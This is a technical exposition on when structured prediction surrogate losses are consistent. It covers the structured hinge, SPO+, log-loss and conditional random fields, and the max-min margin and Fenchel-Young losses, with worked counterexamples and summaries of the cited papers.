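| Task cost | Is it a distance? | Do every three outputs have a median? | Is the hinge consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference between ratings | yes | yes | yes |
| Path length in a tree | yes | yes | yes |
| 0-1 cost, three or more labels | yes | no | only with a majority |
| Squared difference between three or more ratings | no | no | no, even with a majority |
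| Hamming cost, two binary parts | yes | yes | yes |
| Hamming cost, three or more binary parts | yes | yes | only with a majority |
| Hamming cost, parts with three or more values | yes | no | only with a majority |
| Hamming cost on permutations of three or more items | yes | no | only with a majority |

The squared difference is not a distance, because it is 4 between one star and three, while the two single steps between them add up to only 2. With this task cost, minimising the structured hinge can lead to a suboptimal guess even when one rating has more than half the probability. If the ratings have probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the best guess is two stars, with an expected squared error of 0.9. The scores (0, -1, -4) minimise the expected hinge loss, at 2.6, but they decode to one star, with an expected squared error of 1.3.

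The Hamming cost fails the condition if even one part can take three or more values. Consider three taggings of a sentence that differ only at one word, where each has a different tag. Any two are at the smallest nonzero distance, so no other tagging lies between them, and the three have no median, just as with the 0-1 cost. Part-of-speech tagging with the Hamming cost, a standard use of the structured hinge, therefore fails the condition.

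Permutations arise when a program matches the points in one image to those in another, and the Hamming cost counts the wrong matches. The arrangements 132, 213 and 321 each swap two of the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and any two of them differ in all three places. They have no median, because it would have to differ from each of them in one and a half places.

Counting mismatched road segments, the obvious cost for routes, has the same problem. Suppose three routes have ten segments each and share none of them. Any two are then 20 mismatches apart, so a median would have to be 10 mismatches from each. It would then have to share half its segments with each of the three routes, which is impossible because those shares add up to one and a half times its length.

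When an output consists of yes-or-no parts, taking the majority value of each part always gives a median. Nowak-Vila and colleagues show that the hinge is consistent for two such parts, even though the four possible outputs form a square rather than a tree. They leave open whether their necessary condition is also sufficient in general.

The structured hinge is not consistent when the task cost L is the number of wrong bits, as an example with three bits shows. The outputs 000, 110, 101 and 011 get a score of 0, and the other four get -1. The hinge loss is then 2 whenever one of the first four outputs occurs. Suppose only those four can occur and none has probability above 1/2. Two draws from the distribution can then be coupled so that they never match, and any two of the four outputs differ in two bits, so H_M = 2 and these scores are optimal. They are therefore optimal both when 000 has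 probability 0.4 and the other three have 0.2 each, and when 110 has probability 0.4 and the other three have 0.2 each. The best prediction is 000 in the first case and 110 in the second, so no decoding rule can recover both from the same scores.

This counterexample requires a model that can give every bit string its own score. If a string's score is the sum of scores for its bits, the hinge loss splits into a sum of binary hinges, one for each bit. Minimizing each hinge selects the more probable value of its bit, which is the optimal prediction under the Hamming cost. Restricting the scores this way restores consistency here, but it also rules out scores for pairs of neighbouring parts, which are a major reason to use structured models.

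### How often is there a majority?

For most structured costs, the guarantee depends on a single output having more than half the probability. This can happen however many outputs are possible, but small doubts about the parts multiply, as in the earlier tagging example. If mistakes are independent and equally likely at each word, the best tagging of a 20-word sentence has more than half the probability only when the best tag for each word has a probability above 0.966. For 100 words, the threshold is 0.993. When mistakes tend to occur together, they affect fewer sentences, so a single tagging is more likely to have more than half the probability.

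Human choices are less likely to meet the majority condition when there are several good options. If drivers divide evenly between three sensible routes, no route has a majority, even if every driver chooses carefully. Nowak-Vila and colleagues describe the condition as a requirement that the task be close to deterministic, which seems fair.

### A hinge for the inputs of an optimisation problem

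Sometimes the data contain more than the best output. For instance, a navigation company observes the travel time on every road segment and can work out afterwards which route would have been fastest. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) introduces a training loss for this situation.

Let c be the vector of travel times, and let a decision w list the segments that a route uses, so that the route takes c·w minutes. The model predicts a vector ĉ, and a solver returns w*(ĉ), the fastest route according to the prediction. The penalty of interest is the regret, c·w*(ĉ) - c·w*(c), which is the time lost by not knowing c. Like other task costs, it jumps when the decision changes, so Elmachtoub and Grigas replace it with a convex upper bound called SPO+:

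max_w [c·w - c·w*(c) - 2ĉ·w] + 2ĉ·w*(c).

This is a structured hinge loss. The observed output is the route w*(c) that was fastest, the score of a route w is -2ĉ·w, and the task cost is the regret of w. Unlike the costs above, the regret depends on the whole vector c and not only on which route was fastest, so the results about trees do not apply.

Because total time is a sum over segments, the best decision depends on the noise only through the mean travel times c̄. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that c̄ is the only minimiser of the expected SPO+ loss when the noise is continuous, with a positive density everywhere, and centrally symmetric. Central symmetry means that c̄ + e is as likely as c̄ - e for every error e. Normally distributed errors satisfy both conditions. The theorem also assumes that there is more than one feasible decision and that the best decision for c̄ is unique.

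The proof shows what symmetry contributes. The slope of the expected loss at a prediction ĉ is

2E[w*(c)] - 2E[w*(2ĉ - c)].

At ĉ = c̄, the vector 2c̄ - c is c reflected through the mean. Under symmetry it has the same distribution as c, so the two terms of the slope cancel. Since the loss is convex, a zero slope makes c̄ a minimiser, and the positive density makes it the only one.

Neither symmetric noise nor continuous noise is enough on its own to make the structured hinge consistent. Elmachtoub and Grigas give an example with symmetric noise that takes only two values, where one of the minimisers leads to a wrong decision. In another example, the noise is continuous but asymmetric, and the only minimiser is ĉ = 0, which makes every decision look equally good.

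*Risk Guarantees for End-to-End Prediction and Optimization Processes* (Ho-Nguyen and Kılınc-Karzan, 2020) explains that when there are two options and the noise is skewed, the SPO+ minimiser has the sign of the median difference between them, whereas the right decision depends on the mean. Suppose a motorway is 5 minutes faster than a back road on 80% of days and 40 minutes slower on the other 20%. The motorway is 4 minutes slower on average, but minimising SPO+ selects it because it is faster on most days. Travel times are often skewed this way, since a traffic jam can add far more time than an empty road can save.

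The 0-1 cost is another special case. If each label is a decision, and c is 0 for the correct label and 1 for every other, SPO+ becomes a multiclass hinge. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınc-Karzan prove that when every label has a probability below 1/2, the only minimisers of SPO+ give all labels the same value, as with Crammer-Singer. The continuity condition does not hold here because the noise takes only a few values. In their simulations with four classes, linear models trained with SPO+ made noticeably more errors than those trained with squared error.

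Squared error on the travel times, ‖ĉ - c‖², is consistent for any noise with a finite variance, because its minimiser is always the mean. Consistency is therefore no reason to prefer SPO+ over squared error. The reason has to be that concentrating on the errors that change decisions may help when the model is too simple to represent the true means.

### From exact to approximate minimisation

Consistency concerns the exact minimum of the training loss, which training never quite reaches. A risk bound limits how much regret can remain when the loss is close to that minimum. For squared error, Ho-Nguyen and Kılınc-Karzan prove that, for any distribution, the excess regret is at most the diameter of the feasible set times the square root of the excess squared error.

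No such uniform bound exists for SPO+, even when the noise is continuous and symmetric. Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, show this with noise that forms two narrow clusters on either side of the mean. As the clusters shrink, the SPO+ loss of a fixed wrong prediction comes arbitrarily close to the minimum, while the prediction's excess regret stays the same. Each of these distributions satisfies the conditions for consistency, but the guarantee weakens as the clusters shrink.

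To exclude such cases, Liu and Grigas require the density of the noise to be at least a fixed fraction of a normal density centred on the mean. They then show that an excess SPO+ loss of order ε² keeps the excess regret below ε for feasible sets with flat sides and corners, which include those of the usual route problems. If the model class contains the true mean function and is not too rich, the excess regret after n examples is at most of order n^(-1/4), so halving this bound requires 16 times as much data. The constants are also poor, because one factor shrinks exponentially with the number of coordinates of c and is already below 10^(-11) with 20 coordinates.

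The bound improves to order n^(-1/2) when the boundary of the feasible set is smoothly curved, as in portfolio problems with a diversification requirement, and the noise has a suitable rotational symmetry. On such sets a small change in ĉ moves the best decision only slightly, whereas on a set with corners the decision can jump. Liu and Grigas note that squared error already has the faster rate on sets with corners, and they leave open whether SPO+ can match it. *Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method with Dependent Data* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2024) extends this kind of analysis to time series where successive observations are dependent but the dependence fades with time.

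## What does log-loss recover, and what must be added to decide well?

With unlimited data and unrestricted scores, minimising log-loss recovers the whole conditional distribution q. Unlike the structured hinge, log-loss does not depend on the task cost or on one output having a majority of the probability. We can use q to work out the best prediction for any cost, but the highest-scoring output is only guaranteed to be best under the 0-1 cost. For other costs, the decoding rule has to take the cost into account.

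### Recovering the probabilities

Let p be the softmax of the scores v. The expected log-loss is -Σ_y q_y log p_y, which we can split into two terms:

Σ_y q_y log(q_y / p_y) - Σ_y q_y log q_y.

The second term, including its minus sign, is the entropy of q, which does not depend on the scores. The first term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the fitted one, so it is the excess risk.

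To prove that log-loss is strictly proper, we need to show that the divergence is positive unless p = q. For every positive t, log t is at most t - 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = p_y / q_y and summing over the outputs that can occur gives

Σ_y q_y log(q_y / p_y) ≥ Σ_y q_y (1 - p_y / q_y) = 1 - Σ_y p_y ≥ 0.

The first inequality is an equality only if p_y = q_y for every output y that can occur. The values of p on these outputs then sum to 1, so p is zero on all other outputs and p = q.

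Taking logarithms of the softmax shows which scores achieve this:

v_y = log q_y + c,

where c is any constant that is the same for all outputs. As in the binary case, the score of an output with probability zero falls without limit.

For q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), where the Crammer-Singer loss leaves a tie, the log-loss optimum scores the first label higher than the others by log(0.4/0.3), about 0.29. The most probable output always has the highest score at the optimum, so log-loss is consistent for the 0-1 cost whatever the noise. However, the optimum can be only slightly better than a tie. In this example, the expected loss is 1.089 at the optimum and 1.099 at a tie.

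The hinge loss cannot recover probabilities in this way because it reaches zero at a finite margin. *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses* (Blondel, Martins and Niculae, 2019) shows that no loss with such a margin can be written as a proper loss composed with an invertible map from scores to probabilities.

### What a conditional random field recovers

The proof above lets every output have its own score, which is impossible with 10^20 taggings. A conditional random field (Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira, 2001) scores the parts of an output and adds up the scores. In tagging, the parts are usually each word's tag and each pair of neighbouring tags.

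Let φ(y) be a list of zeros and ones that records which parts the output y contains, and let θ be the list of part scores, so that v_y = θ·φ(y). The expected log-loss is then

log Σ_y exp(θ·φ(y)) - θ·μ, with μ = Σ_y q_y φ(y).

The vector μ holds the expected part features, which here are the true probabilities of the parts. The slope of the loss with respect to θ is

Σ_y p_y φ(y) - μ.

At the minimum the slope is zero, so the model gives every part its true probability. It need not give every complete output its true probability, because many distributions can have the same part probabilities μ. The random field is the one with the highest entropy. Its log-probability, log p_y, is a sum of part scores minus a constant, so the average of log p_y is the same under p and under any q with the same μ. The divergence from q to p is therefore the entropy of p minus the entropy of q. This cannot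 be negative, so q cannot have higher entropy than p.

Suppose the outputs are three-bit strings, and 000, 011, 101 and 110 each have probability 1/4. Any two of the bits are then equally likely to be 00, 01, 10 or 11. A random field that scores only single bits and pairs of bits fits these pair probabilities exactly by giving each of the eight strings probability 1/8. The four strings that occur therefore get half their true probability, and the four that never occur get a total probability of 1/2.

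Whether this matters depends on the task cost. Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2019), in *A General Theory for Structured Prediction with Smooth Convex Surrogates*, consider costs of the form

L(y, y') = ψ(y)·φ(y') + c,

where the vector ψ(y) depends only on the prediction and c is a constant. Averaging over the observed output y' gives an expected cost of ψ(y)·μ + c, so the part probabilities are all we need. The Hamming cost has this form, as does any cost on a sequence that adds up terms for neighbouring pairs. The 0-1 cost on whole sequences generally does not. In the three-bit example, the random field gives the correct expected Hamming cost for every prediction, but it cannot tell that 111 never occurs.

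### The most probable output can be the wrong choice

Even when a model recovers every probability, highest-score decoding can give a poor decision. This can happen under Hamming loss when the output has two binary parts, with probability 0.4 for 00, 0.3 for 10 and 0.3 for 11.

| Output | Probability | Log-loss score | Hinge score | Expected Hamming cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.4 | -0.92 | -0.5 | 0.45 |
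| 10 | 0.3 | -1.20 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 11 | 0.3 | -1.20 | -0.5 | 0.55 |
| 01 | 0 | falls without limit | -1 or lower | 0.65 |

The most probable output is 00, but the best prediction is 10. The first digit is 1 with probability 0.6 and the second is 0 with probability 0.7, so 10 has the more probable value for each digit. It also never gets both digits wrong, whereas 00 does whenever the output is 11.

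The structured hinge built with the Hamming cost gives 10, although no output has a majority. The hinge scores in the table have an expected loss of 0.7, twice the lowest expected task cost. No scores have a lower expected loss, because 10 lies between 00 and 11 and we can pair up the probability around it, as the transport argument requires. Log-loss with highest-score decoding gives 00 instead.

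This comparison favours the hinge because it was trained with the right cost. If the user switches to the 0-1 cost, the log-loss scores are still optimal and the right answer becomes 00. The hinge needs retraining, and its new scores leave 00, 10 and 11 tied because no output has a majority.

### Putting the cost into the decoding

The remedy for log-loss is to predict the output with the lowest expected cost under the fitted distribution:

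ŷ = argmin_y Σ_y' p_y' L(y, y').

For the Hamming cost, when any combination of values is allowed, this means choosing the most probable value of each part. In the example, the rule gives 10. For a sequence, the forward-backward algorithm computes each part's probabilities in time of the same order as the Viterbi algorithm.

Cost-aware decoding also works for routes. Suppose the cost is the number of road segments that appear in only one of the predicted route and the driver's route, and let m_s be the probability that the driver uses segment s. Adding segment s to the predicted route changes the expected cost by 1 - 2m_s, because it adds a mismatch if the driver avoids the segment and removes one if the driver uses it. The best prediction is the route whose segments have the lowest total of 1 - 2m_s, which a shortest-path algorithm can find on a network without loops. A random field that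 scores individual segments recovers every m_s.

Blondel and colleagues describe highest-score decoding as taking the mode of a distribution, and computing part probabilities as taking its mean. Nowak-Vila and colleagues connect the two by multiplying all the scores by a number γ. As γ grows, the distribution concentrates on the highest-scoring output, and the part probabilities approach that output's zeros and ones. Cost-aware decoding therefore depends on the scale of the scores, although highest-score decoding does not. In the two-part example, the probability that the first part is 1 falls from 0.60 at γ = 1 to 0.53 at γ = 2 and 0.46 at γ = 3, so a model whose scores are three times too large picks 00 even with the right decoding rule.

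The squared loss ½‖v - φ(y)‖² also estimates part probabilities, since its minimiser is μ, and it is consistent when combined with cost-aware decoding. *Structured Prediction with Projection Oracles* (2019) describes its weakness as ignoring, during training, which outputs are possible. A linear model fitted this way can predict a part probability of -0.1. With log-loss, the softmax always produces part probabilities that some distribution over the outputs could have.

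However, the softmax requires a sum over all outputs, which is intractable when the outputs are permutations. A common workaround for matching points in two images is to train with a separate log-loss for each point's partner. An assignment algorithm then finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total probability, which is the right decoding rule for the Hamming cost.

All these guarantees also hold when the log-loss is approximately minimised, but the bound on the excess task loss shrinks only as the square root of the excess log-loss.

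### Two verdicts on random fields

Published statements about the consistency of random fields seem to contradict each other. Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove that random fields are consistent for any cost that decomposes over the model's parts. In their later paper on max-min margin Markov networks, they explicitly add the condition that the cost enters in decoding, because log-loss cannot include it in training. But Mohri and Zhong (2026) write in *Linear-Core Surrogates* that the random field's log-likelihood often lacks consistency guarantees for costs such as the Hamming cost.

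They mean different things by consistency. Mohri and Zhong build on *Structured Prediction with Stronger Consistency Guarantees* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023), which always decodes by the highest score and requires a surrogate to work for every task cost. A loss that leaves out the task cost cannot meet this requirement, because its minimising scores, and so the highest-score prediction, are the same for every cost. In the two-part example, the best prediction is 00 under the 0-1 cost but 10 under the Hamming cost.

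A few months before their general theory, Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi wrote in *Sharp Analysis of Learning with Discrete Losses* (2018) that random fields are consistent only for the 0-1 cost, and only when the model can represent the true distribution. That claim applies to highest-score decoding. *Structured Prediction with Projection Oracles* reports that random fields are generally inconsistent with highest-score decoding, along with a positive result that uses a decoding rule matched to the cost.

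One of the negative theorems concerns a different loss. The loss that Mao and colleagues call the conditional random field is

max_{y'≠y} log(1 + exp(L(y', y) + v_y' - v_y)).

It takes a maximum over rivals where the ordinary log-loss takes a sum. This maximum creates the corner that Tewari and Bartlett found in the Crammer-Singer loss, so the failure is unsurprising. Mohri and Zhong cite this result when discussing random fields, but the baselines in their experiments minimise the ordinary log-loss. The two-part example shows that their verdict is still correct for those baselines when decoding picks the highest-scoring output.

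Whether a tagger trained with log-loss has a guarantee for the Hamming cost therefore depends on how it decodes. It has one if it outputs the most probable tag for each word, but no general guarantee if it outputs the most probable complete tagging.

Mohri and Zhong prefer to keep highest-score decoding because nearly all deep learning applications use it. In that case, the cost has to enter the training loss. The structured logistic loss of Mao and colleagues does this with

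-Σ_y' (1 - L(y', y)) log p_y',

for costs between 0 and 1. Averaged over the observed outputs, the weight on log p_y' is 1 minus the expected cost of predicting y'. By the properness proof, the fitted probabilities are proportional to these weights, so the best prediction gets the highest score. In the two-part example, the fitted probabilities are 0.325 for 10, 0.275 for 00, 0.225 for 11 and 0.175 for 01.

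The scores now suit highest-score decoding, but they no longer give the true probabilities, and a new cost function requires retraining. The differences between scores can also become very small. Suppose an output has twenty independent binary parts, and the more probable value of each has probability 0.9. The best output then scores only log(0.90/0.86), or about 0.05, higher than an output that differs from it in one part. Under ordinary log-loss, the difference is log 9, or about 2.2. With limited data, a difference as small as 0.05 could be hard to estimate.

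### When the model is too small

Because log-loss is strictly proper, the true distribution uniquely minimizes expected log-loss over all distributions. If the model cannot represent the true distribution, minimizing log-loss gives the representable distribution closest to it in KL divergence, averaged over inputs. That distribution does not always lead to the best decision.

If the model in the two-part example can score only single parts, the best fit treats the parts as independent and gives 10 a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and 00 a probability of 0.28. Highest-score decoding then picks 10, but the right choice under the 0-1 cost is 00. The model could pick 00 by scoring 0 above 1 in both places, but the distributions that do so are further from the true distribution.

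Corro (2023), in *On the inconsistency of separable losses for structured prediction*, proves that this kind of failure affects losses commonly used for named entity recognition and dependency parsing. These losses split the log-likelihood into separate terms for the parts, and minimising them may not yield the most probable structure. I would not call this a defect in every application, because the expected Hamming cost depends only on the part probabilities, and in the two-part example the separate terms lead to the best prediction.

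A more serious problem arises when inputs share parameters, because the model may then be unable to match even the part probabilities at each input. Take a binary classifier whose score is wx, where w is its only parameter. Suppose 80% of inputs have x = 1 and a probability of 0.7 for the label +1, while the other 20% have x = 10 and a probability of 0.2. Since x is always positive, the classifier must predict the same label for every input. Predicting +1 gives an error rate of 0.40, and predicting -1 gives 0.60.

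Log-loss chooses -1. Its slope at w = 0 is

0.8 × 1 × (0.5 - 0.7) + 0.2 × 10 × (0.5 - 0.2) = 0.44,

so the loss falls as w becomes negative, and it reaches its minimum near w = -0.09. The inputs with x = 10 are rarer, but a change in w moves their scores ten times as far, so they have more influence on the fit. More data would not help, and neither would the hinge loss, whose slope at w = 0 is 0.88 and which also leads to a negative weight. Adding an intercept solves the problem for log-loss, because the model can then match both probabilities exactly.

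Fisher consistency still matters for restricted models. *A Hybrid Loss for Multiclass and Structured Prediction* (Shi, Reid and colleagues, 2014) proves that it is necessary for parametric consistency, the corresponding property for parametric models such as random fields. But it is not sufficient for finding the best decision a model can make, as the classifier above shows. A reward model that omits something demonstrators care about can force a similar compromise.

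## Can the max-margin loss be repaired?

Nowak-Vila and colleagues describe two corrections to the structured hinge. The first makes it consistent for some costs where the original fails, including the 0-1 cost. The second makes it consistent for every task cost. Both keep the cost in the training loss, so neither has to estimate output probabilities first, as log-loss does.

### Where the hinge goes wrong

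Let L(z, p) be the expected cost of predicting z when the output follows a distribution p, and let v·p be the average score under p. If the cost is symmetric, we can write the structured hinge as

S_hinge(v, y) = max_p [L(y, p) + v·p] - v_y,

where p ranges over all distributions. As in the transport argument, allowing random choices does not change the maximum.

The problem is that the bracket in the new form contains the cost of predicting y under p, even when y is a poor prediction under p. Suppose there are three labels with tied scores, the cost is 0-1, and label 1 occurs. The loss is 1, which is reached by any p that gives label 1 zero probability. But the best prediction under such a p has an expected cost of at most 1/2.

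One remedy is to exclude these distributions from the maximum. The other is to keep them but count only the cost of the best prediction.

### Leaving out distributions

The restricted-max-margin loss takes the maximum only over distributions for which the observed output is Bayes-optimal:

S_RM(v, y) = max over p with y in B(p) of [L(y, p) + v·p] - v_y.

With two labels and the 0-1 cost, p must give the observed label a probability of at least 1/2. This constraint only halves the hinge loss, so the result is still the binary support vector machine.

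With three labels, the restriction changes which scores have the lower expected loss. For q = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the expected loss is 0.60 for the scores (1, 0, 0) and 0.67 for tied scores. Under the uncorrected hinge, it is 1.20 and 1.00 respectively.

Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove that the restricted loss is consistent whenever the hinge loss is consistent. It is also consistent for any cost under which a Bayes-optimal output always has positive probability. The 0-1 cost meets this condition because its Bayes-optimal output is the most probable of the K labels, which has probability at least 1/K.

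The squared difference between ratings does not qualify. If half the reviewers give one star and half give three, the best guess is two stars, which nobody gave. The restricted loss is inconsistent for this cost. In the earlier example with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the scores (0, -1, -4) minimise both the expected restricted loss and the expected hinge loss, but they decode to one star when the best guess is two. Their expected restricted loss is 0.70, compared with 0.90 for the scores (-1, 0, -1), which decode to two stars.

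Here the restriction causes the error. When a reviewer gives three stars, a guess of one star has a squared error of 4, but the loss for the scores (0, -1, -4) is only 2, because the maximum leaves out every distribution that puts most of its weight on a one-star rating. A different decoding rule would not help, because the same scores are also optimal for the probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, where one star is the best guess.

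The Hamming cost fails the condition too. If 110, 101 and 011 are equally likely, the best prediction is 111, which never occurs. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for sequence tagging. Nowak-Vila and colleagues also leave open whether efficient algorithms exist for maximising over the restricted set when outputs are structured.

### Counting only the best prediction's cost

The max-min-margin loss keeps all the distributions but replaces L(y, p) with H_L(p), the lowest expected task cost under p:

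S_MM(v, y) = max_p [H_L(p) + v·p] - v_y.

The name comes from the minimum over predictions inside H_L. This loss is consistent for every task cost, and the main part of the proof is short. Under the true distribution q, the expected loss is

max_p [H_L(p) + v·p] - v·q.

Choosing p = q shows that this is at least H_L(q). Now let z be a Bayes-optimal prediction and give each output y' the score -L(z, y'). Then v·p is -L(z, p), and H_L(p) never exceeds L(z, p), so the maximum is zero. The remaining term is L(z, q), which equals H_L(q), so these scores are optimal. The output z has the highest score because L(z, y') is positive for every other output y'.

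If z is the only best prediction and every output can occur, these optimal scores are unique up to an added constant, and they depend on q only through z. Under the 0-1 cost, for example, the scores are (1, 0, 0) whether q is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) or (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). If the outputs are demonstrated routes and the cost counts mismatched segments, each route's score is minus its number of mismatches with the best route, however strongly the drivers prefer the best route.

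The max-min loss is not a generalisation of the binary support vector machine. Let d be the lead of the observed label over the other one. The hinge is max(0, 1 - d), while the max-min loss is

max(0, (1 - d)/2, -d),

which has kinks at both 1 and -1. When d is just below zero, the prediction is wrong and the task cost is 1, but the max-min loss is only about 1/2. The restricted loss is also about 1/2 there. So neither corrected loss is an upper bound on the task cost, which supports Lin's objection to judging surrogates by that property.

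Approximately minimising the max-min loss also gives a good guarantee. In their 2020 paper, Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove for symmetric costs that the excess task cost is at most a constant C times the excess max-min loss. For the 0-1 cost with K labels, C is K. For the Hamming cost, C is the largest constant of any single part, so with ten possible tags it is 10, regardless of sentence length. When the excess loss falls by a factor of 100, this bound also falls by a factor of 100, while the corresponding bound for log-loss falls by a factor of only 10. For matching problems, where the outputs are permutations of M items, the basic theorem gives a constant of M!, but a more careful argument with a weaker assumption reduces it to M.

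### A game against an adversary

The max-min loss first appeared in work on adversarial prediction. *Consistent Robust Adversarial Prediction for General Multiclass Classification* (Fathony, Asif and colleagues, 2018) brings together a series of papers that Brian Ziebart and co-authors had published since 2015. Adversarial prediction keeps the task cost instead of substituting something easier to minimise, as most methods do, and replaces the observed outputs in the training data with those of an opponent.

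For every input, a predictor chooses probabilities for its predictions to minimize the expected task loss, and an adversary then chooses probabilities for the outputs to maximize it. The adversary's choices must reproduce certain averages from the training set, such as how often each tag occurs with each word, because otherwise it could ignore the data.

To turn the game into a training loss, Fathony and colleagues attach a Lagrange multiplier to each of these averages. A multiplier acts as a price that the adversary pays or receives for changing the corresponding average. Let φ(x, y) be the features of output y for input x and θ the vector of multipliers, and define the score of y as v_y = θ·φ(x, y). The minimax theorem allows the players to move in either order, and the problem then splits into a separate game for each training example. The value of one such game is

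max_p [min_z L(z, p) + v·p] - v_y,

which is the max-min loss. The scores are therefore the prices that keep the adversary consistent with the data, and the lowest average training loss equals the value of the original game. It follows that if the true conditional distribution satisfies the adversary's constraints, the predictor's expected cost on the training inputs is at most that value. With a finite sample the true averages match the observed ones only roughly, so the condition holds only roughly as well.

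For the 0-1 cost, the adversary has a simple best strategy: choose a set A of labels and make them equally likely. The loss becomes

max_A [(Σ_{i in A} v_i + |A| - 1) / |A|] - v_y.

There are 2^K - 1 possible sets, but we can find the best one by sorting the labels by score and adding them one at a time until the value falls. With scores (1, 0.8, 0), the value is 1 for the top label alone, 1.4 for the top two and 1.27 for all three. The adversary therefore mixes the top two labels. The loss is 0.4 if the true label is 1, 0.6 if it is 2 and 1.4 if it is 3.

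The game also suggests another decoding rule, which matters when predictions tie. Fathony and colleagues prove that highest-score decoding is consistent when the best prediction is unique, but it can fail when several are tied for best. Suppose a patient has illness A with probability 0.4, illness B with probability 0.4, and is healthy with probability 0.2. Treating the wrong illness costs 2, treating a healthy patient costs 0.5 and sending an ill patient home costs 3. The two treatments tie at an expected cost of 0.9, and sending the patient home has an expected cost of 2.4. If we set the scores for A, B and healthy to minus the cost of treating A in each case, we get (0, -2, -0.5). Doing the same for treating B gives (-2, 0, -0.5). Both vectors minimise the expected max-min loss. Because the loss is convex, their average (-1, -1, -0.5) minimises it too, but its highest score is for "healthy",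 so highest-score decoding sends the patient home.

Fathony and colleagues avoid this by decoding with the predictor's optimal strategy in the game. For the averaged scores, the predictor then chooses each treatment half the time and never sends the patient home. They prove that this decoding always achieves the lowest expected task loss, even when the allowed predictions differ from the possible outputs, as when the predictor may abstain.

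Finding the optimal strategies takes more computation than finding the highest-scoring output. For a general cost over K labels, Fathony and colleagues solve a linear program whose worst-case running time grows as K^3.5, which makes it impractical for 10^20 taggings. Nowak-Vila and colleagues represent both players' strategies by the probabilities of the parts and alternate between improving one and the other. For a sequence, each step takes time of the same order as the Viterbi algorithm. Approximate steps can also be computed efficiently for permutations, where log-loss is intractable.

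### One family with log-loss

Log-loss and the max-min loss have the same form,

S(v, y) = max_p [H(p) + v·p] - v_y,

where H is a concave measure of the uncertainty in p that is zero when one output is certain. For log-loss, H is the Shannon entropy -Σ_y p_y log p_y. The softmax of the scores then reaches the maximum, which equals log Σ_y exp(v_y). For the max-min loss, H is H_L, so uncertainty means the expected cost that remains after the best prediction.

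Blondel and colleagues study such losses under the name of Fenchel-Young losses. They write Ω for -H and define the loss as

Ω*(v) + Ω(y) - v·y,

where y stands for the vector that represents the observed output, and Ω*(v) = max_p [v·p - Ω(p)] is the convex conjugate of Ω. The Fenchel-Young inequality guarantees that this is never negative.

For every loss in the family, the lowest expected loss under q is H(q), so the shape of H determines how much of q can be recovered from the optimal scores. With log-loss, H is Shannon entropy, which is strictly concave, so each score vector is optimal for only one distribution and q can be recovered. H_L consists of flat pieces, one for each prediction, and all the distributions on a piece share an optimal score vector, so the scores identify the best prediction but not q.

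The structured hinge does not fit this form because the expression inside its maximum contains L(y, p), which depends on the observed output y. In a Fenchel-Young loss, y affects only the last term, so averaging over the outputs leaves the maximum unchanged. Averaging the hinge combines a different maximum for each y. Its lowest expected loss is the value of the transport problem described earlier, which need not be proportional to H_L.

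Blondel and colleagues include the hinge in the family as a "cost-sensitive" loss by letting Ω depend on y. Because y is unknown at prediction time, they must drop the cost term and decode with the plain scores. This mismatch between training and prediction is harmless for some costs, such as distances on a tree, but is not guaranteed to be harmless in general.

### Embedding, and a simpler test for consistency

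Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner introduced a general account of piecewise-linear surrogates in 2019. As Nowak-Vila and colleagues summarise it, a surrogate embeds a task cost L if each prediction z has its own score vector at which the surrogate loss on every observed output y equals L(z, y). That vector must also minimise the expected surrogate loss exactly when z is Bayes-optimal. Finocchiaro and colleagues proved that a surrogate embeds a cost if and only if the lowest expected surrogate loss equals the lowest expected cost for every q.

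The max-min loss embeds every task cost, using the scores -L(z, y') as the vector for z. The structured hinge embeds twice the task cost when the outputs form a tree. The restricted loss does not embed the squared difference, because in the rating example its lowest expected value is 0.70, while the lowest expected cost is 0.90. Embedding is stronger than consistency. Log-loss does not have this property, because its optimal scores vary continuously with q and cannot correspond to a finite list of predictions.

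Indirect elicitation is a weaker property than calibration and is easier to check. It is the earlier requirement that every score region fit inside a prediction region. For piecewise-linear convex losses, it is equivalent to calibration with a suitable decoding rule, so it is enough to examine the exact minimisers. *Consistency Conditions for Differentiable Surrogate Losses* (Khurana, Kimpara and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is not always enough for curved losses.

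Their first counterexample is binary prediction with labels +1 and -1, where abstaining has a target loss of 1/4. Abstaining is best when the probability of +1 is between 1/4 and 3/4. The surrogate loss (1 - uy)² + |u|, where u is the score, is lowest at u = 0 for exactly those probabilities. Indirect elicitation therefore holds with a decision rule that abstains at u = 0 and otherwise predicts the sign of u. But a score of 0.01 is nearly optimal when the labels are equally likely, and the rule then predicts +1, with an expected target loss of 1/2 instead of 1/4. Extending the range in which the rule abstains does not help, because every nonzero score near 0 is optimal for some probability at which predicting a label is better.

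The kink at zero causes the problem. Khurana and colleagues prove that indirect elicitation implies calibration for convex, differentiable losses with a single score, if each label's loss has a bounded, non-empty set of minimisers. Squared error meets this condition, but logistic loss does not, because it keeps falling as the score grows.

With two or more scores, differentiability no longer guarantees calibration. In another of their examples, one score vector is optimal for a whole line segment of distributions. One end of the segment touches the boundary between two predictions, and the rest lies on one side of it. Distributions just across the boundary have optimal scores very close to that vector, and these scores must decode to the other prediction. Calibration fails because these scores are also almost optimal along the rest of the segment, where that prediction is wrong.

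Khurana and colleagues therefore propose strong indirect elicitation, which rules out this kind of contact with a boundary. It is no harder to check, because it also involves only exact minimisers. Under the same condition on the minimisers, it is sufficient for calibration when the loss is convex and differentiable, and also necessary when the loss is strongly convex as well, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some quadratic.

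### The 2020 experiments

Nowak-Vila and colleagues compared the max-min loss with the structured hinge and with random fields trained by log-loss. They divided each data set at random 14 times, using 60% for training, 20% for choosing the regularisation strength and 20% for testing. All three methods used Gaussian kernels and made 50 passes over the data. These are five of the average test losses:

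| Data set | Max-margin | Random field | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
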